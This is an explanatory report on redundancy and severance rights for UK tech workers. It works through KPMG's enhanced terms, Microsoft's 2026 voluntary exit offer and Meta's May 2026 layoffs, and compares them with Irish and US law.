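Removing the weekly limit gives nothing extra to someone who earns less than £39,052 a year. Doubling the statutory sum is better for anyone who earns less than twice that, £78,104. An employee on £60,000 with the same age and service would get £9,012 if her employer doubled the statutory sum, but £6,923 if it removed the limit. Staff representatives negotiating for a team with a wide range of salaries should therefore calculate both before choosing one.

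Formulas based on actual pay and service produce the largest sums for most tech workers. In an earlier round of law-firm cuts, Linklaters was apparently paying three months' salary plus three weeks' for each year of service, according to ABA Journal's *Anger over DLA Piper Layoff Pay*. The 34-year-old would get about £53,700 on those terms. The article contrasted them with DLA Piper's offer of one extra month to volunteers.

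Employers often pay more for voluntary redundancy to encourage people to come forward. Deloitte offered up to eight months' full pay in a 2026 voluntary scheme covering nearly 200 audit roles, Scottish Financial News reported. The maximum would be £60,000 for someone earning £90,000 a year. The offer is hard to compare with KPMG's because KPMG gave a minimum and Deloitte gave a maximum.

An employee comparing formulas should check what counts as a week's pay and whether the total includes statutory redundancy pay and notice. "Basic salary" leaves out bonuses, commission and shares, which can make up a large part of a software engineer's income. Two weeks' pay per year is worth £20,769 to the 34-year-old if it includes her statutory payment, and £25,275 if the statutory payment is added. If the £20,769 also had to cover six weeks' notice, only £10,385 would be for redundancy.

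### When the employer has to pay it

Enhanced redundancy pay can be a contractual right or a discretionary payment. An employee with a contractual right can sue for the money. If the payment is discretionary, the employer can usually decide how much to offer and whether to require a settlement agreement.

A right to enhanced redundancy pay may be express or implied, as the law firm Clarkslegal notes. An express right is normally in the employment contract, or in a collective agreement or staff handbook that forms part of the contract. A handbook can contain both binding terms and general information, so its wording matters. In *Keeley v Fosroc International* (2006), the handbook stated that employees with at least two years' service were "entitled" to an enhanced redundancy payment. The Court of Appeal held that this was a contractual promise, even though the handbook did not give the amount.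 Employees will find it much harder to rely on a policy that describes the payment as discretionary and reserves the right to change it.

Past practice can create an implied right to enhanced redundancy pay. An employer that has paid the same enhanced terms in every redundancy round for years may have led its staff to believe it must keep doing so. In *Albion Automotive v Walker* (2002), the Court of Appeal upheld a finding that employees had acquired such a right after a series of redundancy rounds on the same terms.

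Later, in *Park Cakes v Shumba* (2013), the Court of Appeal explained that the central question is what the employer's conduct would have conveyed to a reasonable employee. Repeated payments are not enough if they are equally consistent with the employer being generous each time. These facts help to decide the question:

- How often the employer has paid the enhanced terms, and for how long.
- Whether it has used the same formula each time.
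- Whether it has told the workforce generally about the terms.
- Whether it has described them as an entitlement or as a discretionary payment.
- Whether a written contract contradicts the supposed right.

KPMG's data and technology staff would have a weak case for an implied right to the March terms based on that round alone, because it was recent and KPMG negotiated and changed the terms during consultation. The case would be much stronger if KPMG had paid uncapped weekly pay with an eight-week minimum in every round for a decade, and its managers routinely called this "the KPMG redundancy terms". Employees who want to rely on past practice would benefit from collecting old memos, intranet pages and calculations from former colleagues.

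An employer cannot make an employee give up claims to get money it already owes her under the contract, unless the contractual scheme makes signing a settlement agreement a condition of payment. If the employer refuses to pay, she can claim for breach of contract in an employment tribunal, which can award up to £25,000, or in the ordinary courts. The courts have no such limit and generally allow six years to claim, or five in Scotland, but if she loses there she may have to pay the employer's legal costs. If a contractual scheme entitled the 34-year-old to £45,000, a court claim would be worth at least asking about, because that sum exceeds the tribunal's limit.

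### Why older employees can lawfully get more

Treating people differently because of their age is normally unlawful unless the employer can justify it. The statutory formula pays more for years worked from age 41, and many employers base their own schemes on it. Schedule 9 to the Equality Act 2010 therefore contains an exception for enhanced redundancy payments.

To use the exception, the employer has to start with the statutory age bands and calculate everyone's payment on the same basis. It can remove or raise the weekly pay limit, multiply the amount for each year of service, or multiply the total. It can also include people with less than two years' service. A company that pays everyone three times the statutory sum does not need to justify giving a 50-year-old more than a 30-year-old with the same service.

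An employer that sets its own age bands loses this protection. If it paid two weeks' pay per year of service to staff under 45 and four weeks' pay to everyone else, it would have to show that the difference was a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Helping people who find it harder to get new jobs could be such an aim, but the employer would need to explain why it chose 45 and doubled the payment.

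Paying a fixed number of weeks' pay per year of service avoids age bands but still tends to favour older people, because they have usually served longer. Employers can often justify this as a reward for loyalty. KPMG's flat minimum instead helps recent joiners, who are often younger. The statutory exception does not mention such a minimum, so an older employee could in theory ask KPMG to justify it. KPMG could answer that the minimum gives people with little service some money to live on while they look for work.

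### Unvested shares

Many technology companies pay part of their staff's salary in restricted stock units, which are promises to hand over shares on future dates if the employee still works there. On those dates the shares "vest", meaning the employee owns them. Redundancy can cancel any units that have not vested, and for a senior engineer these may be worth far more than the redundancy pay.

Some share plans treat a redundant employee as a "good leaver" who keeps some or all of her unvested shares, often in proportion to the time worked since the grant. Others cancel unvested shares on the day the job ends, whatever the reason. American parent companies often run one plan for staff worldwide, so Delaware or California law may govern a London employee's share plan.

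A few days' difference in the end date can determine whether an employee receives shares. Suppose the 34-year-old receives shares worth £6,000 every quarter, with the next vesting on 15 November 2026. In the earlier example of 120 London redundancies, she receives notice on 9 November. If the employer ends her job that day with pay in lieu of notice, she may lose the £6,000, which is more than her statutory redundancy pay. If she stays employed for her six weeks' notice, she should receive the shares, unless the plan stops vesting when someone gets notice or stops active work. With three months' notice, her job would end on 9 February 2027, six days before the 15 February vesting. Extending her employment by a week could cost the employer about £1,700 in salary and give her another £6,000 in shares.

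She may not be able to recover lost shares through a claim. In *Micklefield v SAC Technology* (1990), an employer dismissed a director shortly before he could exercise his share options. The plan stated that leavers had no right to compensation for losing their options, and the High Court enforced the clause. Similar clauses are now common.

The local subsidiary often cannot change the group's share plan, but it may be able to agree a later leaving date or pay cash for the lost shares. An employee who negotiates either should have it written into the settlement agreement. Many agreements include a clause replacing all earlier promises, so an encouraging email from a manager may be worthless once the employee signs.

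Save As You Earn schemes let employees save from their wages to buy their employer's shares at a fixed price. Employees made redundant normally have six months after leaving to buy shares at that price with the money they have saved.

### Bonuses

Bonus rules commonly require an employee to be still employed, and not under notice, on the payment date, so someone who leaves in October can miss a December bonus for work she finished in September.

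KPMG's memo excluded the March group from a full-year 2026 bonus. For the 34-year-old, a bonus of 10% of salary would be £9,000, almost as much as the £9,340 enhancement on KPMG's terms. Losing it would offset most of the enhancement, unless she would have lost the bonus under her contract anyway.

KPMG's financial year ends on 30 September, so people who left in October had worked the whole year and had a better argument for a bonus than colleagues who left in July. They would still need to check whether the scheme required them to be employed when KPMG paid the bonus.

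If a contract promises a bonus for meeting fixed targets, an employee who meets them and satisfies the other conditions can claim it as a debt. A discretionary bonus gives the employer much more freedom, but the Supreme Court confirmed in *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015) that an employer must exercise a contractual discretion rationally and in good faith. A company would struggle to defend giving a top-rated employee no bonus solely because she was about to leave, unless the scheme allowed it to consider that.

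Employees should also check for repayment clauses, which let some tech companies reclaim a signing bonus or relocation payment if someone leaves within a year or two. Some clauses exempt redundancy, but others apply whatever the reason for leaving. An employee can ask the company to waive repayment as part of the settlement.

### Restrictions on the next job

A promise not to join a competitor, approach clients or recruit former colleagues can still apply after redundancy. These restrictions are enforceable only if they protect a legitimate business interest and go no further than reasonably necessary. For KPMG's client-facing consultants, a ban on approaching clients they recently worked with would be easier to defend than a ban on working for any consultancy.

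An employer that closes a product may find it harder to justify keeping its engineers away from rivals because it has less to protect, though it may still have confidential plans or source code that a competitor could use. Its case also depends on how long the restriction lasts and how much the employee knew.

An employer breaks the contract if it dismisses someone without the notice her contract requires and the contract has no clause allowing pay in lieu. Since the House of Lords' decision in *General Billposting v Atkinson* (1909), an employee dismissed this way has generally been free of the contract's restrictions on what she does after leaving. Many settlement agreements therefore repeat those restrictions as new promises, and an employee who doesn't notice this before signing may be bound by them again.

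She can ask the employer to remove or shorten the restrictions, which may do it little harm if it no longer needs her work. A three-month ban that delayed a new £90,000 job by the same period would cost the 34-year-old £22,500 in salary before tax, more than twice the enhancement on KPMG's March terms. If she already has a job offer, her adviser should see it before she signs the agreement.

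## Microsoft: the voluntary exit offer to UK staff

On 26 October 2026, Microsoft offered up to 60,000 employees in the United States, Canada, India and the UK a package to leave voluntarily. According to *Microsoft offers voluntary redundancy to up to 60,000 staff* (Ingham, 2026), the company employs about 6,000 people in Britain. Eligible UK staff have until 9 December to decide, and those who accept will leave on 31 December (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft staff have until 9 December to decide on exit offer*).

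Microsoft calls the scheme a "Voluntary Exit Offer", while the British press calls it voluntary redundancy. Neither name determines whether an employee who accepts is redundant in law. That legal status affects their statutory redundancy pay, their notice and their right to bring a claim.

### Who can accept

The offer is open to staff at level 70 or below on Microsoft's internal scale, if the head of their part of the business opted in. According to *Microsoft buyouts* (Stan, 2026), that includes general managers and some vice presidents, but not corporate vice presidents. There is no minimum age or length of service, and performance is not a factor.

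Aydogan (2026), in *Microsoft offers voluntary exit program to employees in 4 countries*, gives a list of teams that comes from The Verge's unnamed sources:

- Taking part: AI Experiences, Copilot, CoreAI, Windows + Devices, Xbox, finance and human resources.
- Partly taking part: Cloud + AI, MicrosoftAI, and corporate, external and legal affairs.
- Not taking part: marketing, commercial business, discovery and quantum, and security.

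The offer also excludes the sales organisation and, according to Ingham, data centre workers. Two engineers in the same British office could therefore have different choices if one works on Copilot and the other on security.

Nobody has yet reported how many people have accepted. *Microsoft offers exit packages to 60,000 employees* (Devadasan K P, 2026) reports that Microsoft expects fewer than 3,000 people worldwide to accept, or under 5% of those eligible. *Microsoft Confirms About 60,000 Employees Eligible For Voluntary Exit Offer* (Millward, 2026) estimates 18,000, assuming that about the same share of eligible staff will accept as in an earlier, more generous scheme.

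### What Microsoft is offering

The UK terms do not appear to be public. Microsoft is giving staff their exact terms individually, according to Kanchwala's *What Are The Details Of The Voluntary Exit Package*. A spokesperson said the package would be comparable to the company's standard severance, which varies by market, according to OPB's *Microsoft offers voluntary buyouts to a quarter of its workforce* (2026).

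*Microsoft offers voluntary exit to 60,000 employees* (Mithun MK, 2026) gives the most detailed figures, which come from offer documents that Business Insider reviewed. Employees at level 64 and below get one week's base pay for every six months of service, and those at levels 65 to 67 get two weeks' pay, with a maximum of 39 weeks for both groups. Employees at level 68 get 12 months' salary. Shares continue to vest for six or twelve months, depending on length of service, and health insurance continues for a fixed period.

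These terms vary by location, and the article doesn't identify the country they apply to, so UK staff can't assume they will get the same. If they applied in the UK, the 34-year-old on £90,000 with six years' service would get 12 weeks' pay, or £20,769, at level 64 or below. At levels 65 to 67 she would get 24 weeks' pay, or £41,538. Her statutory redundancy pay is £4,506.

### Microsoft's other cuts in 2026

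Microsoft opened its first voluntary retirement programme in April, for US staff only. Employees qualified if they were at level 67 or below and their age and years of service added up to at least 70. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to About 7% of US Workers* (2026) estimated that 8,750 people were eligible, and more than 30% of them accepted. The benefits included severance, continued healthcare and faster share vesting, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft’s Voluntary Retirement Offer*. A UK version would have needed a good justification for the age test, which would treat younger employees less favourably than older ones with the same service.

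In July, Microsoft cut about 4,800 jobs, or 2.1% of its global workforce, including around 3,200 at Xbox, its gaming division. *Microsoft's severance package hits up to 39 weeks of base pay* (Tilo, 2026) reports severance of up to 39 weeks' pay plus health benefits. IBTimes UK's *Oracle vs Microsoft vs Salesforce Severance Packages* (2026) identifies the 39-week maximum as a term of the US package. Thirty-nine weeks' pay would be £67,500 for someone on £90,000 a year.

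Microsoft's announcement of the July cuts did not include a UK figure. Xbox began the year with several British studios, including Rare in Leicestershire, Playground Games in Leamington Spa and Ninja Theory in Cambridge, so some of the cuts may have affected UK staff. But the number of UK jobs affected can't be estimated from the global total, because games companies often cut whole projects or studios instead of spreading job cuts evenly.

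Amy Coleman, Microsoft's chief people officer, also announced in July that four gaming studios would move to new management, but she did not name them in her memo, *The latest in our company transformation*. A change of owner does not by itself make a British studio's staff redundant. If the new owner buys the company that employs them, their employer stays the same. If it buys only the business, their contracts normally transfer to the new owner with their length of service intact.

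### When a volunteer is legally dismissed

In an ordinary voluntary redundancy, the employer needs fewer people, asks for volunteers and gives notice to those it chooses. The law treats this as a dismissal even though the employee wanted to go, as the High Court confirmed in *Burton, Allton & Johnson v Peck* (1975). The employee can therefore qualify for statutory redundancy pay.

An employer and employee can instead agree to end the contract. In *Birch v University of Liverpool* (1985), two employees applied to leave under an early retirement scheme and the university accepted. The university wanted to reduce its staff, but the Court of Appeal held that the contracts had ended by mutual agreement, so neither employee could claim a redundancy payment. In *Scott v Coalite* (1988), the Employment Appeal Tribunal reached the same result for employees who chose early retirement after their employer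 had given them notice of redundancy.

An employee who leaves because she expects to lose her job has usually resigned. In *Morton Sundour Fabrics v Shaw* (1966), an employer warned a man that his department would close but gave no date. He found another job and left. The court held that he had not been dismissed, because a warning about future redundancies is not notice to end a particular employee's contract. A Microsoft employee who hears rumours of a cut in 2027 and resigns in January would not have been dismissed either.

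| | Redundancy dismissal | Mutual agreement | Resignation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory redundancy pay | Yes, after two years' service | No | No |
| Notice | The employer must give it or pay for it | Whatever the two sides agree | The employee gives it |
| Ordinary unfair dismissal claim | Possible | No | Only if the employer's conduct justified leaving |
| Counts towards collective consultation | Yes | Generally no | Generally no |

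Microsoft's offer has features of both a redundancy scheme and a mutual agreement. Coleman presented it as a choice for people already considering leaving, which resembles the scheme in *Birch*. But she also told staff that it gave divisions "another way to adapt their workforce to changing needs", which sounds more like redundancy. A tribunal would look at the UK documents and how each job actually ended. Before accepting, employees can ask Microsoft to confirm in writing whether it will dismiss them for redundancy.

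Whether Microsoft made the 34-year-old redundant or her job ended by mutual agreement could affect her notice. If she accepted on 9 December and Microsoft gave her notice of redundancy that day, she would have 22 days' notice, but the legal minimum is six weeks. Unless she gave up the right to this pay, Microsoft would owe her about £4,900 for the remaining 20 days, or more if her contract gives her longer notice. If the job ended by mutual agreement, she would get notice pay only if the agreement provided for it.

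The £30,000 tax exemption can cover a payment for agreeing to leave as well as redundancy pay. But if an employee leaves without serving her full notice, tax law normally treats part of any payment above statutory redundancy pay as wages. With six weeks of unserved notice, the 34-year-old would owe income tax and National Insurance on about £10,000 of the package. A payment for retiring can be taxable in full, so it is risky to describe an exit as retirement. Shares that vest after she leaves are also generally taxable as pay.

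An employee who volunteers for redundancy and is dismissed can still claim unfair dismissal, but having volunteered makes the claim harder to win. In *White v HC-One Oak* (2022), a care home receptionist volunteered for redundancy and later alleged that the process had been a sham. An employment tribunal struck out her claim without a full hearing because she had volunteered. The Employment Appeal Tribunal reversed that decision because a tribunal still had to examine why and how the employer had dismissed her. A valid settlement agreement would normally prevent such a claim.

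### How volunteers count towards the consultation threshold

Volunteers count towards the threshold of 20 for collective consultation if their employer is going to dismiss them for redundancy. In *Optare Group v Transport and General Workers Union* (2007), a bus manufacturer selected 17 people for compulsory redundancy after three others had volunteered. The Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld a finding that the volunteers had been dismissed too. That brought the total to 20, so the company should have consulted collectively.

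The number of UK volunteers could be large enough to require collective consultation. If UK staff were eligible and accepted at the worldwide rates Microsoft expects, about 80 would leave. This is a very rough estimate, because the mix of teams in Britain may differ from the worldwide mix. If Microsoft proposed to dismiss 20 to 99 people at one establishment on 31 December, it would have had to start consulting by 1 December, so it could not have waited until the 9 December deadline to count the volunteers.

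Microsoft could argue that it was not proposing any dismissals, because it set no target and would keep everyone if nobody accepted. That argument would be strong if those claims were true and the exits were by mutual agreement. It would be much weaker if managers had already decided to make compulsory cuts if too few people volunteered, because Microsoft would then be planning redundancies even though it had not yet decided who would go.

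### Whether to accept or stay

Microsoft says its voluntary exit offer matches standard severance, although volunteers usually expect more than people who have no choice. A spokesperson told The Register that the offer was not a buyout because it included no financial incentive beyond those terms. An employee who stays and loses her job later might therefore get the same package, as well as her salary in the meantime.

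She has no guarantee of that. Coleman warned in July that there would be "more changes ahead" and that other parts of the business would need to make similar changes. Microsoft could also make its terms less generous, unless UK staff have a contractual right to them.

The table shows what the 34-year-old would receive between 31 December 2026 and 30 June 2027, assuming the reported formula for level 64 and below applied to her and she completed six years' service on 31 December. The figures are before tax and leave out notice pay, shares and benefits.

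| What happens | Salary | Leaving payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She accepts and starts a similar job on 1 January | £45,000 | £20,769 | £65,769 |
| She accepts and starts a similar job on 1 April | £22,500 | £20,769 | £43,269 |
| She accepts and has no job by 30 June | £0 | £20,769 | £20,769 |
| She stays and keeps her job | £45,000 | £0 | £45,000 |
| She stays and is redundant on 30 June, on the same formula | £45,000 | £22,500 | £67,500 |
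| She stays and is redundant on 30 June, on statutory pay only | £45,000 | £4,506 | £49,506 |

The offer is best for someone who was going to leave anyway, because she would get nothing if she resigned. A Fortune article (2026) on the April programme made a similar point about people who want a change, fear dismissal for poor performance, or think they can find another good job.

An employee who wants to stay has less reason to accept. If the £20,769 were tax-free, it would replace about 17 weeks of her take-home pay, and finding a comparable job could take longer. If she stayed and was later made redundant with only statutory redundancy pay, she would get £16,263 less than the exit package. That is about nine weeks' salary, which she would have earned by early March, leaving notice pay aside.

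An employee who turns down the offer also keeps some legal protection. In a compulsory redundancy, Microsoft would have to consult her, select fairly and look for other work for her. The search for other work could be valuable because, according to Coleman, Microsoft moved more than 4,000 people into new roles in a year. People who accept the offer leave on 31 December 2026, one day before the cap on compensation for unfair dismissal ends. The cap would not apply to her if she stayed and lost her job on or after 1 January 2027.

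Her decision could still depend on something the table leaves out. If £15,000 of shares would continue to vest after she left, the offer would be worth much more to her. Continued health insurance is probably worth less to a British employee than to an American one, because she can use the NHS. She should also check whether any insurance she has for her mortgage or income covers voluntary redundancy, since many policies exclude it.

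### Why an employer may refuse a volunteer

An employer may turn down a volunteer who is the only engineer who understands its payment system, or may have more volunteers than it needs. It may also turn someone down if their team has no surplus staff, because it would have to recruit a replacement. Coleman said Microsoft's divisions decided whether to take part based on their priorities, customer commitments and workforce needs.

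Employers may also reject volunteers because of cost. In *HM Land Registry v Benson* (2012), an employer with a fixed budget chose the volunteers who would cost least, which put staff aged 50 to 54 at a disadvantage because their early retirement terms were expensive. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that this was justified because the employer could not afford to accept everyone. An employer that rejected volunteers because of their sex or race could not use this defence.

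An employer that refuses a volunteer may have to justify dismissing someone who wanted to stay. If two testers do the same job and the company dismisses one after refusing the other's offer to leave, it would need a good reason, such as the volunteer's greater skill, to show that it had acted reasonably.

Whether an employer can turn down volunteers also depends on how the scheme is worded. An employer that invites people to apply can usually still refuse them. If it makes a firm offer to a named employee and she accepts it on the stated terms, she may have a binding contract, which the employer can't withdraw from merely because too many of her colleagues also accepted. Microsoft staff should check whether their email contains an invitation or a firm offer before they resign or accept another job.

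## Meta: the same job cut in the UK, Ireland and the US

On 20 May 2026, Meta began cutting about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce. It told US staff that they had lost their jobs, but told Irish staff only that they might lose theirs. Its US severance formula would give the 34-year-old on £90,000 about £48,500, nearly 11 times the £4,506 she would get in UK statutory redundancy pay. This overstates the difference, because it compares a company's offer with a legal minimum and includes notice pay only in the US figure.

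### From the April memo to the May emails

Janelle Gale, Meta's chief people officer, announced the cut on 23 April in a memo reprinted in full in Business Today's *'Letting go of meaningful contributors'* (2026). She wrote that Meta would normally have settled more details first, but the news had leaked. Meta also closed about 6,000 vacancies. Gale said the aim was to run the company more efficiently and offset its other investments. Meta planned to spend $125 billion to $145 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, and analysts at Evercore estimated that the layoffs would save about $3 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta First Asked Employees to Work From Home*.

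The first emails reached Singapore at 4am local time on 20 May, and staff in Britain and the US were due to hear early that morning in their own time zones (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026)). Meta was also moving 7,000 people into AI work. It required some to join a new engineering team, but said those who joined would be safe from the layoffs.

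Many employees expected another round later in the year. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told staff in May that he did not expect more company-wide layoffs in 2026. At the end of August, Stan (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* that Meta had considered cutting some teams by up to 60%, but cancelled the second round when its AI agents underdelivered.

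### What Meta offered in the US

NDTV published the email that Meta sent to its US staff. It put them on a "non-working notice period", during which they kept their salary and benefits but lost access to Meta's systems. The package had four main parts:

- Severance of 16 weeks' base pay plus two weeks for each completed year of service, minus the notice period.
- Health insurance premiums for 18 months, for employees and dependants already on their plan.
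- Any shares that vested on or before the last day of employment.
- Three months of help with finding a job.

With six completed years, the 34-year-old would get 28 weeks' pay, or £48,462. Her notice pay would be deducted from this, and the rest would be severance. In Washington state the cuts took effect on 22 July, according to Outlook Business' *Meta cuts 1400 jobs in Washington as AI restructuring gathers pace*. That was nine weeks after the emails, so on the same timetable she would receive £15,577 as salary during her notice and £32,885 as severance.

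Press reports often missed this. IBTimes UK's *Meta Severance Revealed* calculated that someone with five years' service would get at least 26 weeks' pay, which is correct only if the 26 weeks include notice.

Employees also had to sign a separation agreement to receive severance. If the 34-year-old refused, she would keep her notice pay but lose the £32,885. If she found another job at Meta at least a week before her last day, she would stay employed and get no severance.

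### What US law requires

The main federal law on large layoffs, the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, generally requires employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. A layoff counts if at least 500 people at one site lose their jobs within 30 days, or at least 50 people who make up at least a third of the site's workforce. Closing a site or a unit within it also requires notice if at least 50 people lose their jobs.

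Employers that break the rule can owe each employee up to 60 days' pay and benefits. The Act does not require severance. Where the Act does not apply, most American employers can dismiss people without notice unless a contract or state law provides otherwise.

Meta's notice in King County, Washington, covered 1,395 employees. LayoffTracker's *Meta Platforms Inc* (2026) dates it 22 May, 61 days before the layoffs took effect. Salesforce, the business software company, followed a similar timetable. It filed notices on 5 August for 133 jobs that would end on 5 October, according to IBTimes UK's *Salesforce Cuts 133 More Jobs Across California and Washington* (2026).

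Some states go further than federal law. California's law covers layoffs of 50 or more people, even if they make up less than a third of the workforce. Salesforce's notices included 74 jobs at its San Francisco headquarters, probably too small a share of the site to trigger the federal Act. New Jersey also requires severance in many large layoffs, at one week's pay for each full year of service. The 34-year-old would get £10,385 there, the same as under the British formula without its limit on weekly pay.

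IBTimes UK reported that California law required about eight of Meta's 16 basic weeks. This is roughly right as a measure of cost, but the law requires 60 days' notice, or about eight and a half weeks, rather than severance pay. Meta's formula lets it count those weeks towards the package, so only the rest is voluntary.

### Ireland: 350 jobs at risk

Meta emailed about 350 of its 1,800 Irish employees on 20 May to say they were "potentially impacted", according to RTÉ's *Big fears in Big Tech sector over Artificial Intelligence job losses*. That is 19% of its Irish workforce, nearly double the global rate. If Meta cut all these jobs, its Irish headcount would fall below 1,500, half what it was four years earlier.

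The cautious wording reflects Irish law, which requires employers to consult before giving notice of collective redundancies. Meta notified the Department of Enterprise, and sources told RTÉ that Irish law would determine the timetable (*Around 350 Irish-based jobs under threat at Meta*). A month earlier, the day after Gale's memo, the company had not yet filed a notice, according to The Journal's *Meta yet to inform Irish Government of layoff plans*.

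Ireland's Protection of Employment Act 1977 sets lower thresholds for consultation at small offices than British law does. The duty to consult begins at five redundancies within 30 days at an establishment with 21 to 49 employees, and at 30 redundancies within the same period at one with 300 or more. The employer must start consulting at least 30 days before it gives the first notice of dismissal, and must notify the minister at least 30 days before the first dismissal takes effect.

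If Meta began consulting on 20 May, it could give notice from 19 June at the earliest. An employee with six years' service is entitled to four weeks' notice, so her job could end on 17 July. Eurofound's *Meta, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026), a factsheet from the EU agency that tracks large job cuts, gives 20 May as both the announcement date and the start of the employment effect. The first of these employees could not lawfully have lost their jobs that day.

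Irish statutory redundancy pay is two weeks' pay for each year of service plus one extra week, for employees with at least two years' service. Weekly pay above €600 does not count, a limit that dates from 2005. This report assumes the limit is unchanged in 2026, which employees should check. Six years' service gives 13 weeks' pay, or €7,800 at the limit. At an assumed exchange rate of 87p to the euro, that is £6,786.

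Meta's Irish package does not appear to be public, but other employers in Dublin have paid far more than the minimum. For example, TikTok's 2026 formula there would give the 34-year-old £52,500, more than Meta's US formula would, even before adding notice.

People who work on Meta's products through another company depend on that company's redundancy terms. Covalen, a Dublin contractor that moderates content for Meta, proposed 700 redundancies in April. Its workers sought fair redundancy terms and planned to strike, according to the Irish Examiner's *Laid off workers at Meta contractor Covalen to mount strike action*. British staff at outsourcing firms also have redundancy rights against their own employer, not the platform they moderate.

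### The UK jobs and the consultation

Gale's memo gave no figures by country, and reports on 20 May gave an Irish total but no UK one. When Meta announced its 2022 cuts, Personnel Today reported that the number of British jobs affected was also unknown. Applying the global 10% rate to Meta's British workforce would be unreliable, because the same method would have predicted 180 jobs at risk in Ireland, about half the real number.

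The course of any UK consultation is also unclear, but the law limits how soon Meta could dismiss staff. If its London offices count as one establishment, and Meta proposed 100 or more redundancies there and began consulting on 20 May, the first dismissal could not take effect before 4 July. For 20 to 99 redundancies, the date would be 19 June. Gale told staff that "local timelines and processes" would vary.

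Her memo could still help an employee argue that consultation started too late. By 23 April Meta had fixed the size of the global cut and the day it would tell people. If it had also decided roughly how many UK jobs would go, the British employer was probably already proposing redundancies. Meta could answer that a worldwide target was not yet a plan for London, and that Gale told staff the company was "still working through the details".

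The date could also affect the limit on any protective award, because the maximum doubled on 6 April and Reuters reported Meta's plans more than a month before the memo. Meta would owe no award if it consulted properly, and no report suggests that a tribunal has found that it failed to do so.

If Meta moved some London engineers into a protected AI team and then chose redundancies from the rest, the transfers may also have determined who was at risk. An employee could ask who decided on the transfers, what criteria they used and whether she could have done the AI work.

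The cancelled second wave helps her less, because it shows that Meta changed its plans but not that it still needed the people it dismissed in the first wave. She would have a stronger argument if Meta began recruiting for her old work before her notice ended. In *Stacey v Babcock Power* (1986), an employer gave an employee notice of redundancy, then won new work before he left and recruited other people to do it. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that dismissing him without offering him the work was unfair.

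### The UK package and the union response

Meta did not promise its British staff the US formula. Gale wrote that packages outside the US would be "similar but vary by country". That is too vague to create a right to a particular sum, but it suggests that Meta intended to pay more than the UK minimum.

Meta's offers in India are some evidence of what "similar" meant. Meta offered employees there four to six months' salary, according to an Economic Times report that Outlook Business summarised. For the 34-year-old, that would be £30,000 to £45,000. The cuts in India were small and the UK terms could be different, but £4,506 is probably not a good estimate of what Meta offered in London.

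In May, before the emails arrived, a group of British Meta employees started a recruitment drive with United Tech and Allied Workers (UTAW), the union branch involved at TikTok. Eleanor Payne, a UTAW organiser, said staff were "paying the price for management's reckless and expensive bets" on AI, according to a Reuters report carried in RTÉ's *Meta employees launch protest against mouse-tracking tech at US offices*. The drive was also about workplace surveillance and the use of employees' work to train AI systems.

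In *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026), one of the London organisers said that colleagues had previously accepted the risk of a layoff in return for high pay, but were less willing to accept it when it came with monitoring and what the organiser called a lack of respect. By mid-June the campaign had hundreds of sign-ups. The organiser believed that 500 would be enough for union recognition, but the statutory procedure depends on support within the group the union wants to represent, not on a fixed number.

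The drive probably came too late to give UTAW a formal role in the May redundancies, though its members could stand for election as employee representatives and ask for the US formula in the talks. When Meta announced cuts of about 5% in January 2025, the union Prospect called for "a proper consultation" in *Further job cuts at Meta concerning for workers and UK tech sector* (2025).

### The legal minimum in each country

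The table shows what the law would guarantee the 34-year-old in a large layoff in each country, if she earned the equivalent of £90,000 and had no better contractual rights. The US column uses federal law and assumes the WARN Act applies.

| | US | Ireland | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy pay or severance | £0 | £6,786 | £4,506 |
| Minimum notice | 60 days | 4 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Pay for that notice | £14,795 | £6,923 | £10,385 |
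| Total before tax | £14,795 | £13,709 | £14,891 |

The totals are close. Ireland has the highest redundancy payment and the shortest notice, while the US has no redundancy payment and the longest notice. A small change in the exchange rate would not change the comparison much.

The three countries differ far more in a small layoff. If a company cut 15 jobs at an office of 200 people, British and Irish employees would still get their redundancy and notice pay. American employees would normally have no federal right to either, and would depend on their contracts, state law and whatever their employer chose to offer.

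Length of service also makes a large difference. A colleague of the same age with one completed year would get no statutory redundancy pay in Britain or Ireland, and her minimum notice in Britain would be one week, worth £1,731. In a large US layoff covered by the WARN Act, she would get the same 60 days' notice as everyone else. Meta's US formula would give her 18 weeks' pay, or £31,154, including notice. Recent joiners therefore gain the most from packages with a large fixed element.

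### Why the gap narrows

Suppose Meta starts consulting the 34-year-old's representatives in London on 20 May and uses the full 45 days before giving her notice on 4 July. The table compares what she receives with the £48,462 that Meta's formula would give an American colleague from the same date.

| What the UK total includes | UK total | Shortfall against the US package |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory redundancy pay only | £4,506 | £43,956 |
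| Redundancy pay and six weeks' notice | £14,891 | £33,571 |
| The same, plus 45 days' pay during consultation | £25,987 | £22,475 |
| Redundancy pay, three months' notice and 45 days' pay | £38,102 | £10,360 |

Adding notice is clearly fair, because the US figure already includes it. Adding consultation pay is more debatable, because the London employee would normally have to work for it, while her American colleague could spend the whole notice period looking for a job. The 45 days may also not all be extra time, since British notice can overlap with them if consultation finishes early.

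The two can also be compared by how much money each has to live on once her salary stops. The American would leave on 22 July with £32,885 of severance. The British employee would leave with £4,506, on 15 August if she had six weeks' notice or in early October if she had three months' notice. The difference is still £28,379, although the British employee would have had more time on the payroll to find work.

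Removing the £751 weekly limit would raise the 34-year-old's statutory redundancy pay by £5,879, only about 13% of the original £43,956 gap. Most of the rest comes from the number of weeks, since the British formula gives her six and Meta's gives 28 including notice.

Tax reduces the advantage of the American package. The UK's £30,000 exemption would leave £2,885 of a £32,885 redundancy payment taxable. The US has no equivalent exemption, and its Supreme Court confirmed in *United States v Quality Stores* (2014) that ordinary severance is also subject to payroll taxes for Social Security and Medicare.

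Most working-age people in the US get health insurance through an employer. Employees who leave can usually keep it for up to 18 months under a federal law, COBRA, but may have to pay the full premium. Meta's offer to pay it could be worth tens of thousands of dollars to a family. A British employee can use the NHS, so adding the American premium to the gap would overstate how much worse off she is.

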